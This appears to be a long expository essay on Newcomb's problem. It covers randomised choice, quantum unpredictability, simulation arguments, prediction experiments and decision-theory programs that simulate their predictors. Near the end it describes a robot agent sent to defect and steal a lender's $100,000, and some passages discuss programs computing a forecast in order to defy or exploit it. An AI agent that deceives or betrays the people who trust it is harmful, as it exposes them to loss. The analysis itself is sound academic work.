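In the table below, EDT compares plans by how much the chooser would expect to get if she learned she was following each one. The CDT column is for a chooser who is sure she is not a simulation.

| Filling rule | Average payoff in dollars | Payoff at p = 0.51 | Plan that EDT recommends | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's rule: empty for anyone who randomises | 1,000(1 − p) for a randomiser | $490 | One box: $1,000,000 | Both boxes |
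| Full with probability p | 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) | $510,490 | One box: $1,000,000 | Both boxes |
| The same, with 90% accuracy | 1,000,000(0.8p + 0.1) + 1,000(1 − p) | $508,490 | One box: $900,000 | Both boxes |
| Majority of three simulations | 1,000,000(3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p) | $515,488 | p = 0.99983: $1,000,000.08 | Both boxes |
| Full when p is above one half | 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p) when p is above one half | $1,000,490 | p just above one half: almost $1,000,500 | Both boxes |

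Someone who follows CDT's advice averages $101,000 against the predictor with 90% accuracy and $1,000 against each of the others. There is therefore still a large gap between the average winnings of CDT's and EDT's followers when the predictor can't foresee the coin, even where the coin changes EDT's advice. The gap closes only if the follower of EDT reconsiders after settling on her odds and then ignores the coin.

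CDT's advice also changes if she might be a simulation. It recommends one-boxing against a predictor that runs one simulation. If the predictor runs three, CDT permits either p = 0.99983 or always two-boxing.

### What "90% accurate" means for people who randomise

The predictor's accuracy is harder to define when people randomise. In Neal's example, the population is split between people who one-box with probability 0.8 and people who one-box with probability 0.2. An observer who recorded only their choices and winnings would find that one-boxers averaged $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, exactly as if nobody had randomised and R were 0.8.

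Everyone in the 0.8 group finds the opaque box full, so that group averages $1,000,200. Everyone in the 0.2 group finds it empty, and they average $800. Within each group, the people who take both boxes get $1,000 more than the people who take one. One-boxers do better overall only because most of them are in the 0.8 group, where the box is full.

People who know their own odds don't meet Neal's usual condition on what choosers may know about their predictability. So for people who randomise, he suggests a weaker condition, that nothing a chooser knows, including her odds, should change the overall chance that the forecast is right. His population meets this condition, because that chance is 80% in both groups until the coins are tossed.

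A claim of 90% accuracy leaves similar questions open. It could describe a population in which half the people one-box with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. It could also describe the predictor in the third row of the table, which is right about 90% of the people who don't randomise but is right only 75.6% of the time about someone with p = 0.9. Neal mentions another way of scoring forecasts, which counts a forecast as correct if it names the more likely act. A predictor could then be 100% accurate about a woman with p = 0.51 even though she took both boxes 49% of the time.

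A stricter reading would require the predictor to be right at least 90% of the time about each person, whatever odds she uses. A predictor that can't foresee the coin can do no better than to predict the more likely result every time, so it could meet this standard only if nobody used odds between 0.1 and 0.9. An exploiter would then need a p of at least 0.9, and could gain at most $100 over a steady one-boxer. If the standard were 99.99%, she could gain at most ten cents.

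She also can't tell from a good record exactly which rule the predictor uses to fill the box. In Neal's population, a predictor that copied people's odds would be right only 68% of the time, so a record of 80% rules that out. But the record would be the same whether the predictor filled the box for everyone with a p above 0.5 or only for those with a p above 0.79. A newcomer who planned to one-box 51% of the time would get $1,000,490 on average under the first rule and $490 under the second.

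## Physics and experiments up to 2026: whether people can choose unpredictably

Someone who plans to take one box 51% of the time needs a source of chance whose results the predictor can't foresee. The standard problem doesn't supply one. The chooser has pencil, paper and her own head, and the predictor has already examined her. She can still base her choice on various things, which differ greatly in what a predictor would need to know to foresee the result.

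### From habits to quantum devices

| What decides | What the predictor would need to know |
|---|---|
| Habit or whim | How she, or people like her, have chosen before |
| Mental randomising | That she will consult a particular fact, and what the fact is |
| A tossed coin | How she will toss it, and how the coin and the air will move |
| A quantum device | No knowledge is enough: the predictor can work out only the odds |

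Choices made on a whim tend to follow patterns, even though they feel free. A predictor that has seen enough of them can beat chance without understanding anything about brains.

Mental randomising is harder to foresee. If the woman chooses by the digits of her phone number, a predictor must know her plan as well as her number, and she may not think of the plan until the boxes are closed. In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the chooser's mind drifts from the predictor to Andrew, a patronising counsellor who once scolded him at Camp Kirkville for hiding candy bars. The chooser counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor could know all about the camp without knowing that he would count those letters.

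A coin obeys ordinary mechanics, so in principle a predictor could calculate how it will land. But she tosses it after the predictor has examined her, so the predictor would first have to work out when and how hard she will toss it. That depends on her thoughts and muscles, and a tiny error could reverse the result. Counting letters is easier to predict, because a simulation that got her thoughts roughly right would still count to 27.

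A quantum device is different because its result doesn't exist before the device produces it. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explains the evidence with a game. Alice and Bob, who can't communicate, each receive a random bit, 0 or 1, and answer with a bit. They win by giving different answers if both received a 1, and by giving the same answer otherwise. If they settle their answers in advance, they can win at most 75% of the time, for instance by always answering 0. If they share a pair of entangled particles and base their answers on measurements of them, they can win about 85% of the time. Experiments since the 1980s have confirmed, more and more firmly, that particles behave this way. So unless the particles signal to each other faster than light, their results can't all have been settled beforehand.

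One other escape is that a hidden conspiracy could link the particles, the measuring devices and the experimenters' brains, so that everyone always happens to choose the measurements that fit. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft defends a view of this sort. Aaronson replies that such a conspiracy would be compatible with any discovery, and he considers it settled that physics is not deterministic.

The chooser has to use the device after the predictor has made its forecast, so she would have to bring it with her. If she generates a quantum bit at home and memorises it, a good enough examination could find the bit in her memory. Even if she brings the device, the predictor may foresee that she will use it, and what she earns depends on the filling rule.

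### Whether reliable prediction requires a copy of you

Aaronson thinks that a predictor that reliably foresees a person's choice must be able to work out any other fact about her that the choice might depend on. She could randomise mentally by basing her decision on anything about herself, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name had an even number of letters. He calls predicting her choice "you-complete", by analogy with computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would be enough to solve every other problem in the class.

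If something responds to every situation exactly as you would, he sees no test that could show it to be a mere predictor rather than a second copy of you. A reliable Newcomb predictor would therefore have to contain a copy of the chooser.

Readers of his blog challenged the first part. One, Wolfgang, pointed out that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes someone takes, and that this might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that the chooser could bring in the rest of her brain whenever she liked. Another reader doubted that people can base a decision on just any aspect of their experience, given their limited powers of calculation. Wolfgang also suggested that if Aaronson's argument for one-boxing became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it.

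These are good objections to a claim about all predictors. What a predictor needs depends on how people actually choose. Few of them count letters, so a predictor could be wrong about half of those who do and still be right about 90% of people, perhaps by using statistics about people of different backgrounds. Aaronson's claim is more convincing for a predictor that is almost never wrong. Neal limits his own version to accuracies of about 99.99%. At that level, he argues, the predictor must cope with people whose choice depends on whether an old memory happens to surface, or whether their pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation. He sees no way to do this except by simulating their thoughts in detail, along with the room they are sitting in.

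Mental randomising stops working against a predictor that can do this, because the simulated chooser counts the same letters and gets the same total. Someone whose letter count is equally likely to be odd or even gets $1,000,000 when she takes one box and $1,000 when she takes both. She averages $500,500, as she would with a coin whose fall the predictor could foresee.

### What the no-cloning theorem rules out

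Quantum mechanics may prevent a predictor from making a perfect copy. The no-cloning theorem states that no physical process can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. The proof takes a few lines. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination written α·0 + β·1. Suppose a machine copies both 0 and 1 correctly, so that it turns 0 and a blank into 00, and 1 and a blank into 11. Quantum processes act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine turns the combination into

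α·00 + β·11.

Two separate copies of the combination would instead be

(α·0 + β·1)(α·0 + β·1) = α²·00 + αβ·01 + αβ·10 + β²·11.

The two results match only if α or β is zero, so the machine fails on every genuine combination. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement yields a single bit and destroys the rest of the information.

The theorem protects a chooser from being predicted only if her decision depends on quantum states that the predictor can't learn in some other way. If it depends on larger features of her brain, such as the strengths of the connections between neurons, a predictor could in principle measure them without harming her. Aaronson thinks the evidence is overwhelming that the brain computes and stores information classically. But a microscopic event might change a decision. Whether a neuron fires depends on tiny sodium-ion channels opening and closing,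 which the standard equations treat as random. The neuroscientist Christof Koch said that nobody knows how much of this randomness is quantum and how much is ordinary thermal jostling. The difference matters because no law of physics prevents a predictor from measuring thermal jostling.

Neal makes what he calls a somewhat but not highly informed guess that a predictor could probably create a conscious simulation very similar to the chooser. He thinks that for some people, the simulation would still have a significant chance of choosing differently. This seems reasonable given the physics. The theorem rules out perfect copies but sets no minimum error rate for forecasts. If someone has firmly decided to take one box, she and a rough copy of her will probably both take it, whatever her sodium channels do. Someone who wavers until the last moment is much harder to copy accurately enough to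 predict her choice.

A predictor that fills the box in proportion to the odds needs to know the chooser's quantum state to calculate them. Aaronson conceded that the no-cloning theorem might prevent it from learning that state. In 2013 he explored the more radical possibility that some qubits have reached us from the early universe without leaving any large-scale trace that a predictor could have read. If so, nobody could even assign probabilities to their states. He calls these qubits "freebits", and doesn't claim that they exist. The radiation left over from the Big Bang might carry them, but then a person shielded from it deep in a mine would become predictable.

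A chooser whose decision depended on a freebit would defeat a predictor that relies on the odds of each choice, because the predictor couldn't learn those odds. But the chooser wouldn't know the odds either, so she couldn't use a freebit to take one box exactly 51% of the time.

### Quantum strategies

Some physicists have used quantum theory to help the predictor instead of the chooser. Piotrowski and Sładkowski (2002), in *Quantum solution to the Newcomb's paradox*, treat the decision as a qubit, with 0 for taking both boxes and 1 for taking one. An alien predictor, Omega, learns what the chooser intends at the start and fills the opaque box accordingly. The rest of the game has three steps:

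1. A device attached to the boxes turns 0 into an equal combination of 0 and 1 with a plus sign (0 + 1), and turns 1 into one with a minus sign (0 − 1).
2. The chooser either leaves the qubit alone or flips it, which swaps 0 and 1. Flipping 0 + 1 changes nothing. Flipping 0 − 1 gives 1 − 0, which differs only by an overall sign and behaves in exactly the same way.
3. As the boxes open, the device repeats the first operation, which restores the original 0 or 1.

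The chooser may change her mind in the second step, but she ends up with the choice she first intended, so she can't profit from the change. According to *An Introduction to Quantum Game Theory*, the predictor uses its knowledge of quantum mechanics to induce her to confirm its prediction, without being omniscient.

This scheme solves a different problem, because a device overrides the choice after the forecast, whereas in the standard version nothing interferes with it. It also assumes that reaching for a box can be a qubit and that Omega can read intentions. Piotrowski and Sładkowski suggest that Omega could get round the no-cloning theorem by teleporting the chooser's state, but teleportation destroys the original state as it creates the new one, so it can't give a predictor a spare copy to run ahead of time.

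The result also depends on restricting the chooser to flips. Another legitimate quantum operation changes the sign in front of the 1, which turns 0 + 1 into 0 − 1 and vice versa. If she used that instead, the device would return the opposite of her intention. She could start out as a one-boxer, let Omega fill the box, reverse the sign and leave with $1,001,000. This operation would give Mackie's character, who looks like a one-boxer and changes his mind at the last minute, a way to fool Omega.

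### Whether you might be the simulation

If the predictor runs a conscious copy of the chooser, she has to ask whether she is the original or the copy. The copy deliberates before the predictor fills the box, but she has the same thoughts as the original and sees the same two boxes. Pinching herself would not tell the chooser which one she is, because the other does it too. Aaronson and Neal had this idea independently. Neal (2006) mentions in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on it twenty years earlier.

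Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be either. If she is real, taking one box instead of two costs her $1,000, as CDT has always held. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. The advantage of one-boxing is

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, without any influence running backwards in time. The predictor's accuracy isn't part of CDT's calculation, but it does matter under EDT, where Neal finds that the advantage of one-boxing is $999,000 × R. For a nearly perfect predictor, that is almost double CDT's $499,500. Neal explains that CDT counts the effects of only one chooser's decision, when two choosers are making it. If both take one box instead of two, the real chooser gains 2 × $499,500, or $999,000.

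She should take one box if her probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, so the chances don't have to be even. At exactly 1 in 1,001, the two choices have equal expected payoffs. This low threshold makes the argument less sensitive to disputes about how to assign such probabilities. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin and simulates the chooser only if it lands tails. One view keeps the probability of tails at a half and divides it equally between the real chooser and the simulated one, which gives a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. Another view counts one chooser for heads and two for tails, which gives a 1/3 chance. The expected payoff from one-boxing is higher by $249,250 on the first view and by about $332,667 on the second.

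The argument also changes the advice of the imaginary friend who can see inside the opaque box. Neal points out that if the chooser is the simulation, the friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, he will tell her to take one box.

All this assumes functionalism, the view that whatever works in the same way as a conscious mind is itself conscious. Someone who rejects it may hold that the simulation has no experiences. She knows that she has some, so she knows that she is real, and under CDT she should again take both boxes. Neal agrees that this follows if the simulation has no experiences, and thinks such a simulation would be no different from a statistical forecast. Cooper and colleagues suggest instead that, even if the predictor runs no literal simulation, perhaps the chooser should identify with any part of it that is sure to act as she does. This is hard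 to accept for a predictor that looks only at age and education, because no part of it deliberates about boxes and so no part of it could turn out to be the chooser. Aaronson avoids the difficulty only by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your behaviour.

For the argument to work, the simulated chooser must also care what happens to the real one. She will never spend the money, and the predictor will presumably switch her off soon after she decides. If she doesn't care, she should decide as though she were real, because her choice affects her only if she is. EDT and CDT then disagree as before. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the two are almost identical and neither knows which one she is. He adds that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cares only about "me" in the strictest sense would have no reason to care about her future either.

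That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the simulation needs very little sympathy for the real chooser. Most people care about their future selves partly because they expect to have those selves' experiences, and the simulation can't expect to have the real chooser's. But if a chooser is equally likely to be either one, she should take one box even if, as the simulation, she would value the real chooser's million at only just over $1,000. In his 2006 paper, Neal also suggests a chooser who intended to give the money to charity all along. She would have the same reason to want the box full whether she was real or simulated.

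A final objection is that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the chooser in that problem knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes, and someone who may be a simulation doesn't know that. Neal is willing to grant this, but he thinks it would mean that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor can't exist. He concludes that the appeal of one-boxing when the predictor is very accurate is no reason to prefer EDT to CDT, since both recommend one-boxing in that case.

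The argument gives Mackie's character, who plans to deceive the predictor and then take both boxes, a new reason for caution. If he might be the simulation, he can't be sure that the deception is over, and taking both boxes may cause the predictor to leave the real opaque box empty.

### Machines that guess the next move

Nobody can yet simulate a person's thoughts, but since the 1950s machines have been predicting people who try to be unpredictable. The first played matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player who tossed a fair coin each time would win half the rounds on average against any opponent. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* describes a relay machine that Hagelbarger built to play the game against people.

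The information theorist Claude Shannon described a simpler one in a 1953 memo titled "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) explains that a person moves a lever left or right, and the machine makes a secret prediction before each move. The machine scores a point if the prediction is right, and the person scores if it is wrong. The machine searches for certain patterns in the person's moves, stores any it finds and predicts that they will recur. *Boing Boing* reports that it is very difficult to beat.

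*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* describes software versions of both machines. Shannon's beat Hagelbarger's despite being simpler, and the paper's own basic program, which predicts each move from the moves just before it, beat both. Aaronson wrote a similar program that asked the user to press the G and H keys in any order. It predicted each press by checking which letter had usually followed the user's last few letters when they appeared earlier in the sequence, and it was regularly right about 70% of the time.

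An accuracy of 70% is far above the 50.05% at which EDT begins to favour one-boxing. It shows that choosing on a whim gives little protection, and that a predictor can exploit a person's habits without having a copy of that person. But these machines have an easier task than a Newcomb predictor. They see a long run of choices by the same person, whereas a Newcomb chooser plays once, and before the first key press Aaronson's program could only guess. They also predict only the next move, which follows almost at once. The player has nothing at stake that would be a reason to stop and think, and a player who tossed a coin before each press would bring the program's accuracy back to 50%.

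### Brain signals and the time left to reconsider

Other experiments look for signs of the decision in the brain. Benjamin Libet recorded electrical activity from people's scalps while they flicked a finger whenever they felt like it. A signal called the readiness potential began up to a second and a half before the movement, though people may have become aware of their intention only about half a second before moving. As Libet acknowledged, the experiment didn't show how often the signal appeared without a movement following. That figure is needed to know how well the signal predicts movement.

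Later, Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict, four or more seconds ahead, which of two buttons a person would press. They were right about 60% of the time. They left long gaps between trials to avoid merely detecting a habit carried over from one press to the next. As a further check, Aaronson suggests comparing the scan-based predictions with those of a program that sees only the earlier presses. His own program did better than 60% without a scanner, although on a different task.

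The short notice of these predictions is a greater weakness than their modest accuracy. Aaronson contrasts predicting a decision a minute ahead, which leaves time for deliberate choice, with predicting it a tenth of a second ahead, which may capture only a reflex. Neal's chooser has ample time to deliberate, so a prediction made four seconds before she reaches for a box would come too late, because the predictor should have sealed the box long before then.

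Libet's experiment left open whether the readiness potential also appears when someone decides to move and then vetoes the decision at the last instant. A predictor that filled a box based on this signal could be fooled by anyone who changed her mind after it, as Mackie's character does.

In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, Slezak (2013) nevertheless proposes an "easily realizable experiment". He thinks it would confirm his view that Newcomb's problem resembles Escher's impossible staircase, which has no visible flaw at any single point. According to Neal, Slezak proposes that a predictor could use brain signals that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice. He reasons that if the brain has already decided when the predictor reads it, the decision is an ordinary cause of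 what goes into the box. CDT would then recommend deciding on one box, and the conflict with EDT would disappear.

### People who face a pretended predictor

Psychologists can preserve the order of events in Newcomb's problem without a real predictor by telling people that one has already filled the box. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, told 40 people that a successful computer program had predicted their choices from a database, but the program didn't exist. Twenty-six people (65%) took one box and 14 took both.

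Shafir and Tversky saw no good reason to one-box when the choice clearly couldn't influence the program. They attributed the participants' one-boxing to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could affect something already settled, without quite believing that they can. A follower of EDT would reply that one-boxing doesn't require magical thinking if the program is reliable, and the participants had been told that it was.

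*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports a much larger series of experiments, with 1,305 people. One box always held $1, and the other held $3 or nothing, supposedly depending on an AI system's forecast. The system made no real forecasts, and the experimenters gave no figure for its accuracy. In the first study, 41 of 100 people took one box when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when they believed a random wheel had filled the box. In the second study, with 601 people, 45.0% took one box with the AI and 15.3% with a random mechanism. Letting people chat with the AI beforehand made no significant difference.

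After choosing, but before learning what they had won, people in the AI groups estimated that the system was right about 62% of the time. Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI led many of them to reason as EDT recommends, treating their own choice as a sign of what was in the box. But with a possible $3 in one box and a certain $1 in the other, EDT values one-boxing at 3R dollars and two-boxing at 3(1 − R) + 1, where R is the system's accuracy, so it favours one-boxing only if R is above two thirds. At the 62% participants estimated, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14. Some participants may have put the accuracy above two thirds, but one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates on average. Many one-boxers were therefore probably following neither EDT nor CDT.

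Naito and Shirado also found no association between one-boxing and age, other social characteristics or beliefs about free will, which would leave a predictor that relies on personal categories with little useful information. People who knew more about AI, and people who were more willing to take risks, were more likely to take one box. The effect also occurred with human predictors. In a third study, which used everyday stories such as a job interview, people made the equivalent of the one-box choice in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had.

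In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one-boxing for one group and two-boxing for the other. People in the second group one-boxed less and less often, as one would expect when the box they took was always empty. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. In the final round, 30.6% of the second group still one-boxed, so the AI's prediction was right for 69.4% of the group even though it used no information about them.

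## From 2011: programs that can run their own predictor

Neal's chooser has only pencil and paper, so she can't repeat the predictor's calculations. A computer program with the predictor's code and enough time to run it could, and it would then know what was in the opaque box before choosing. In the best-known version of the problem, the program finds the box empty, even though being able to run the predictor seems ideal for fooling it.

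Gary Drescher proposed that version in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev published it as "Agent simulates predictor" in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). Drescher credited Wei Dai and others with earlier examples of the same difficulty.

### How extra computing power loses the million

Drescher's program follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT program works out what would follow logically if its code produced each possible choice, then picks the choice with the best consequences. When the predictor runs a copy of the program, UDT favours one-boxing because the copy makes the same choice.

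In Drescher's problem, the predictor doesn't simulate the program in detail. It relies on a general understanding of the program's decision theory and computing power. The program, on the other hand, can simulate the predictor completely. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The program runs the predictor's procedure and learns the forecast.
2. It treats the forecast as the settled result of a calculation, with a probability of 1 whichever choice it considers.
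3. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under either forecast, so it takes both.
4. The predictor works out that a program of this kind will go through steps 1 to 3, and leaves the box empty.
5. The program's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and it collects $1,000.

The program never fools the predictor, and each predicts the other correctly. The program is like a person who always takes both transparent boxes. Lewis and Richardson doubted that two sides could both finish calculating if each had to follow the other's work. Here both can finish, because the predictor reasons about the program without copying its calculation.

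A weaker program with the same decision theory does better. It can't finish the predictor's calculation, so it still treats the forecast as depending on what its code produces. It takes one box, as the predictor can foresee, and gets $1,000,000. The stronger program's extra computing power has cost it $999,000. But an equally powerful program with the instruction "take one box" would also get the million, so computing power isn't harmful in itself. The stronger program loses because it lets the forecast settle its choice, and the predictor can foresee that too.

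The same thing can happen in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a game in which a human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. The program can simulate the human perfectly. If the human writes 9, the program will predict this and write 1, since any higher number would earn it nothing. A human who understands the program can therefore write 9 and take nine tenths of the money. Against a program that always wrote 5, he could get no more than 5.

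### The version with proofs

Slepnev and others made the problem precise with programs that choose by searching for mathematical proofs. Slepnev's earlier post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a program that looks for proofs of statements such as "if this program takes one box, it gets $1,000,000", and makes the choice with the highest payoff it can prove. The program makes only one choice, so most of its theorems start from a false premise. But the theorem it acts on must be true, because acting on it makes its premise true.

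In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if a program takes both boxes, the statement "if it takes one box, it gets nothing" is true, even if taking one box would have made it rich. Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, points out that a program could find this statement before the more useful one. It would then take both boxes, which makes the statement true.

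Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show in *Embedded Agency* that such a misleading conditional can make a program choose wrongly even when it only has to choose between $5 and $10. The program searches for a proof that it would get more by taking the $5 than by taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

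Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the program will find it and take the $5. The first half of P is then true because the program gets $5, and the second half is true because the program doesn't take the $10. So a proof of P would make P true, and this can be proved from the program's axioms. Löb's theorem (1955) states that if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. So P has a proof, and a program that searches for long enough takes the $5. More thinking makes this mistake more likely, as it does in Drescher's problem. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* constructs a similar case in which a second program supplies the misleading proof.

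In a formal version of Drescher's problem, the program has more computing power and the predictor has stronger axioms. The program searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic never proves anything false. The predictor examines every proof up to a certain length and fills the box only if it finds a proof that the program will take one box. The program looks first for a proof that some choice pays $1,001,000, then that some choice pays $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and acts on the first proof it finds.

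If the box is full, this can be proved in Peano arithmetic by following the predictor's finite calculation to the end. The program then proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, the program proves that taking both pays $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. All this has a short proof in ZFC, which the predictor finds, so it leaves the box empty.

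The result changes if the program and the predictor swap axioms and the predictor has the longer search. The program can no longer follow the predictor's calculation to the end, but it can use ZFC to prove that the predictor's proofs are reliable. It can therefore prove that the box is full if and only if it takes one box. It takes one box, and the predictor confirms this by tracing the program's calculation.

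One reader of Slepnev's post thought that the predictor's stronger axioms gave it an unfair advantage, and that without them it would find no proof of what the program will do. Another complained that Drescher hadn't said what happens to the box when the predictor finds no proof. The answer determines whether a program can exploit the predictor by being too complicated to analyse. If the predictor leaves the box empty when it finds no proof, such a program can get at most $1,000. If it fills the box unless it can prove two-boxing, the program can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

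### Nesov's diagonal method

Nesov's method stops a program from predicting its own choice before it has decided. The program spends a fixed number of steps looking for a proof of what it will do, and if it finds one, it does something else. Scriven's contrarian also defies predictions, but here the prediction would be the program's own. The search never finds such a proof, because the program's axioms prove only truths. If it found a proof that it would take one box, it would take both, and the axioms would have proved something false.

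This also removes the misleading conditionals. Suppose the program has a proof of length L that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and an equally short proof exists that one-boxing pays nothing. Together they imply that the program doesn't take one box, since it can't receive both amounts. The combined proof is only slightly longer than 2L. If the program checks all proofs up to that length, it will find this one and respond by taking one box, which contradicts the proof. So there can't be a misleading proof as short as L.

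The programmer has to know L in advance, which *A model of UDT without proof limits* identifies as the method's flaw. The algorithm in that post instead takes the first suitable argument it finds and uses the diagonal method to protect it from close competitors. A reader of Nesov's post added that L might depend on how many steps the program checks, because that number is part of the code the proofs are about. Nesov agreed that it might.

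Nesov applied the method to the predictor's forecast in Drescher's problem. The predictor tries to prove that the program will take one box, and forecasts two-boxing if it fails. The program spends a limited number of steps trying to prove that the forecast is one-boxing, and takes both boxes if it succeeds. If it did succeed, the predictor would have proved something false, so it can't. The program therefore can't learn during those steps that the box is full.

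Wei Dai objected that a program powerful enough to simulate the predictor would eventually discover a forecast of one-boxing. Nesov replied that the program decides before it has done enough work to simulate the predictor. Early on, it can find a proof that the predictor will forecast one-boxing if the program takes one box, and it acts on that proof. It only has to work out how the forecast depends on its choice, not what the forecast is. Deciding early also keeps the program simple enough for the weak predictor to understand.

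Nesov offered this as a sketch, and his open problems included proving that the program and the predictor would both arrive at one-boxing. Wei Dai also asked how the program would determine which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov suggested that it might treat as many facts as possible this way, provided it could still work out how they depended on its choice.

### Choosing a policy early

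Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses probabilities instead of proofs. His program runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The program first runs the inductor for a short time and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy, a rule for how to act on later findings. It then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to the results.

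The program chooses its policy before it knows the forecast. It can still expect the box to be full if it chooses one-boxing, because the predictor is powerful enough to follow this early stage of the computation. It therefore commits to one-boxing. When it later learns that the box is full, it still takes only that box, as its policy requires.

Demski also considers predictors that respond to probabilities. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the program is at least 95% likely to take one box, the best policy is to one-box with a probability just above 95%. At the usual amounts, this would pay about $1,000,050 on average, $50 more than always one-boxing. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to that probability, always one-boxing is again best. So a program that chooses its policy early may gain a little by exploiting the filling rule with a random choice, but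 the gain doesn't come from running the predictor.

Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick". The program must think for long enough to have sensible beliefs, but must choose its policy before it learns the forecast. He has no general way to find the right moment. If the program chooses earlier, it can handle weaker predictors, but it must rely on cruder beliefs.

Demski also describes a problem in which a troll blows up a bridge if the program crosses it as an experiment. The program sometimes experiments to learn about options it would otherwise avoid. Crossing for any other reason is safe. He sketches an argument, again using Löb's theorem, that the program eventually convinces itself that crossing is always bad. It then crosses only as an experiment, and the troll blows up the bridge each time. Choosing the policy earlier would only delay this. Demski hadn't checked the argument in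 detail but was fairly sure of it.

### Whether a stronger program could make the predictor wrong

In a later discussion with Demski, Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether the problem makes sense. She argued that a program with much more power than the predictor can work out the forecast and do the opposite, so one can't also assume that the predictor is likely to be right the first time the program faces it.

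Demski agreed that the program could do this, but said it had no special reason to, so the predictor had no reason to expect it. The payoffs support his view because a program that always defies the forecast, like the human contrarian, profits only if the box is full. It would therefore need a predictor that fills the box for a program it can't predict. Kosoy is right that greater power can make the predictor unreliable. But if the predictor leaves the box empty when in doubt, the program doesn't get the million, and only the predictor's record for accuracy suffers.

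Kosoy also asked how the program could know that the predictor was reliable, and suggested that it might learn this over many rounds. Suppose the predictor simulates the program successfully as long as the program avoids demanding calculations, and otherwise predicts that it will two-box. The program can then learn that the box is full whenever it uses little computation and takes one box. Demski wanted a program that could do this on its first encounter, and suggested that it could practise on smaller problems of the same kind and learn that deciding early often gives better results.

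### Whether the problem is fair

Some people think that the problem shouldn't count against UDT because it is unfair. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris Leong points out that no decision theory can do well in every situation, because someone could always invent a problem that pays only people who pick the first option in alphabetical order. Defenders of one-boxing reply that Newcomb's problem is different because the payoff depends only on what the chooser decides, not on how she reaches the decision. Leong doubts that this defence covers Drescher's problem, where the predictor can understand only programs that are simple enough.

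One commenter thought a problem was fair if it captured something about the real world, and mentioned the game of writing down numbers. Leong answered that the real world can be unfair too, since in some games other players have a reason to get rid of anyone who becomes too clever. Another exchange concerned whether the problem had a solution. If some theory could handle it without doing worse elsewhere, there would be little point in defining a class of fair problems that left it out. Leong at first expected that doing well on this problem would mean doing badly on others. The reply was that a program could first identify the type of problem and then choose a suitable theory.

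Another suggestion was to imagine a long series of these encounters, with both sides knowing what happened in earlier ones. The predictor could then learn the program's policy from its record without understanding its code, so only the policy would affect the payoff. This makes the problem fair by Leong's standard, but it also changes the problem, because a program meeting the predictor for the first time has no record and the predictor has to go by the code.

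The complaint of unfairness is weaker than it first appears, because the predictor doesn't penalise computing power itself. A powerful program that is sure to take one box still gets the million. The predictor does favour choosers whose decisions it can foresee, but any predictor with limited abilities must do the same.

### Predictors who pay to simulate

The predictor in Newcomb's problem follows a fixed rule and loses nothing if it is wrong. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, replace it with a player who has interests of her own. She can pay a fixed cost to simulate the other player, or act without knowing what he will do. The model was designed with AI agents in mind, since someone with an agent's source code might be able to run it in advance. Simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, including the result of any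 random choice, and the simulator then makes her best response. The other player can't tell whether she has simulated him.

A game from their later work shows what this changes. Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000 and sends a robot to act for him. If Alice walks out, neither gains anything. If she trusts him, they each gain $20,000 if the robot cooperates, but it steals her $100,000 if it defects. Without simulation, Bob does better by sending a robot that defects, so Alice walks out.

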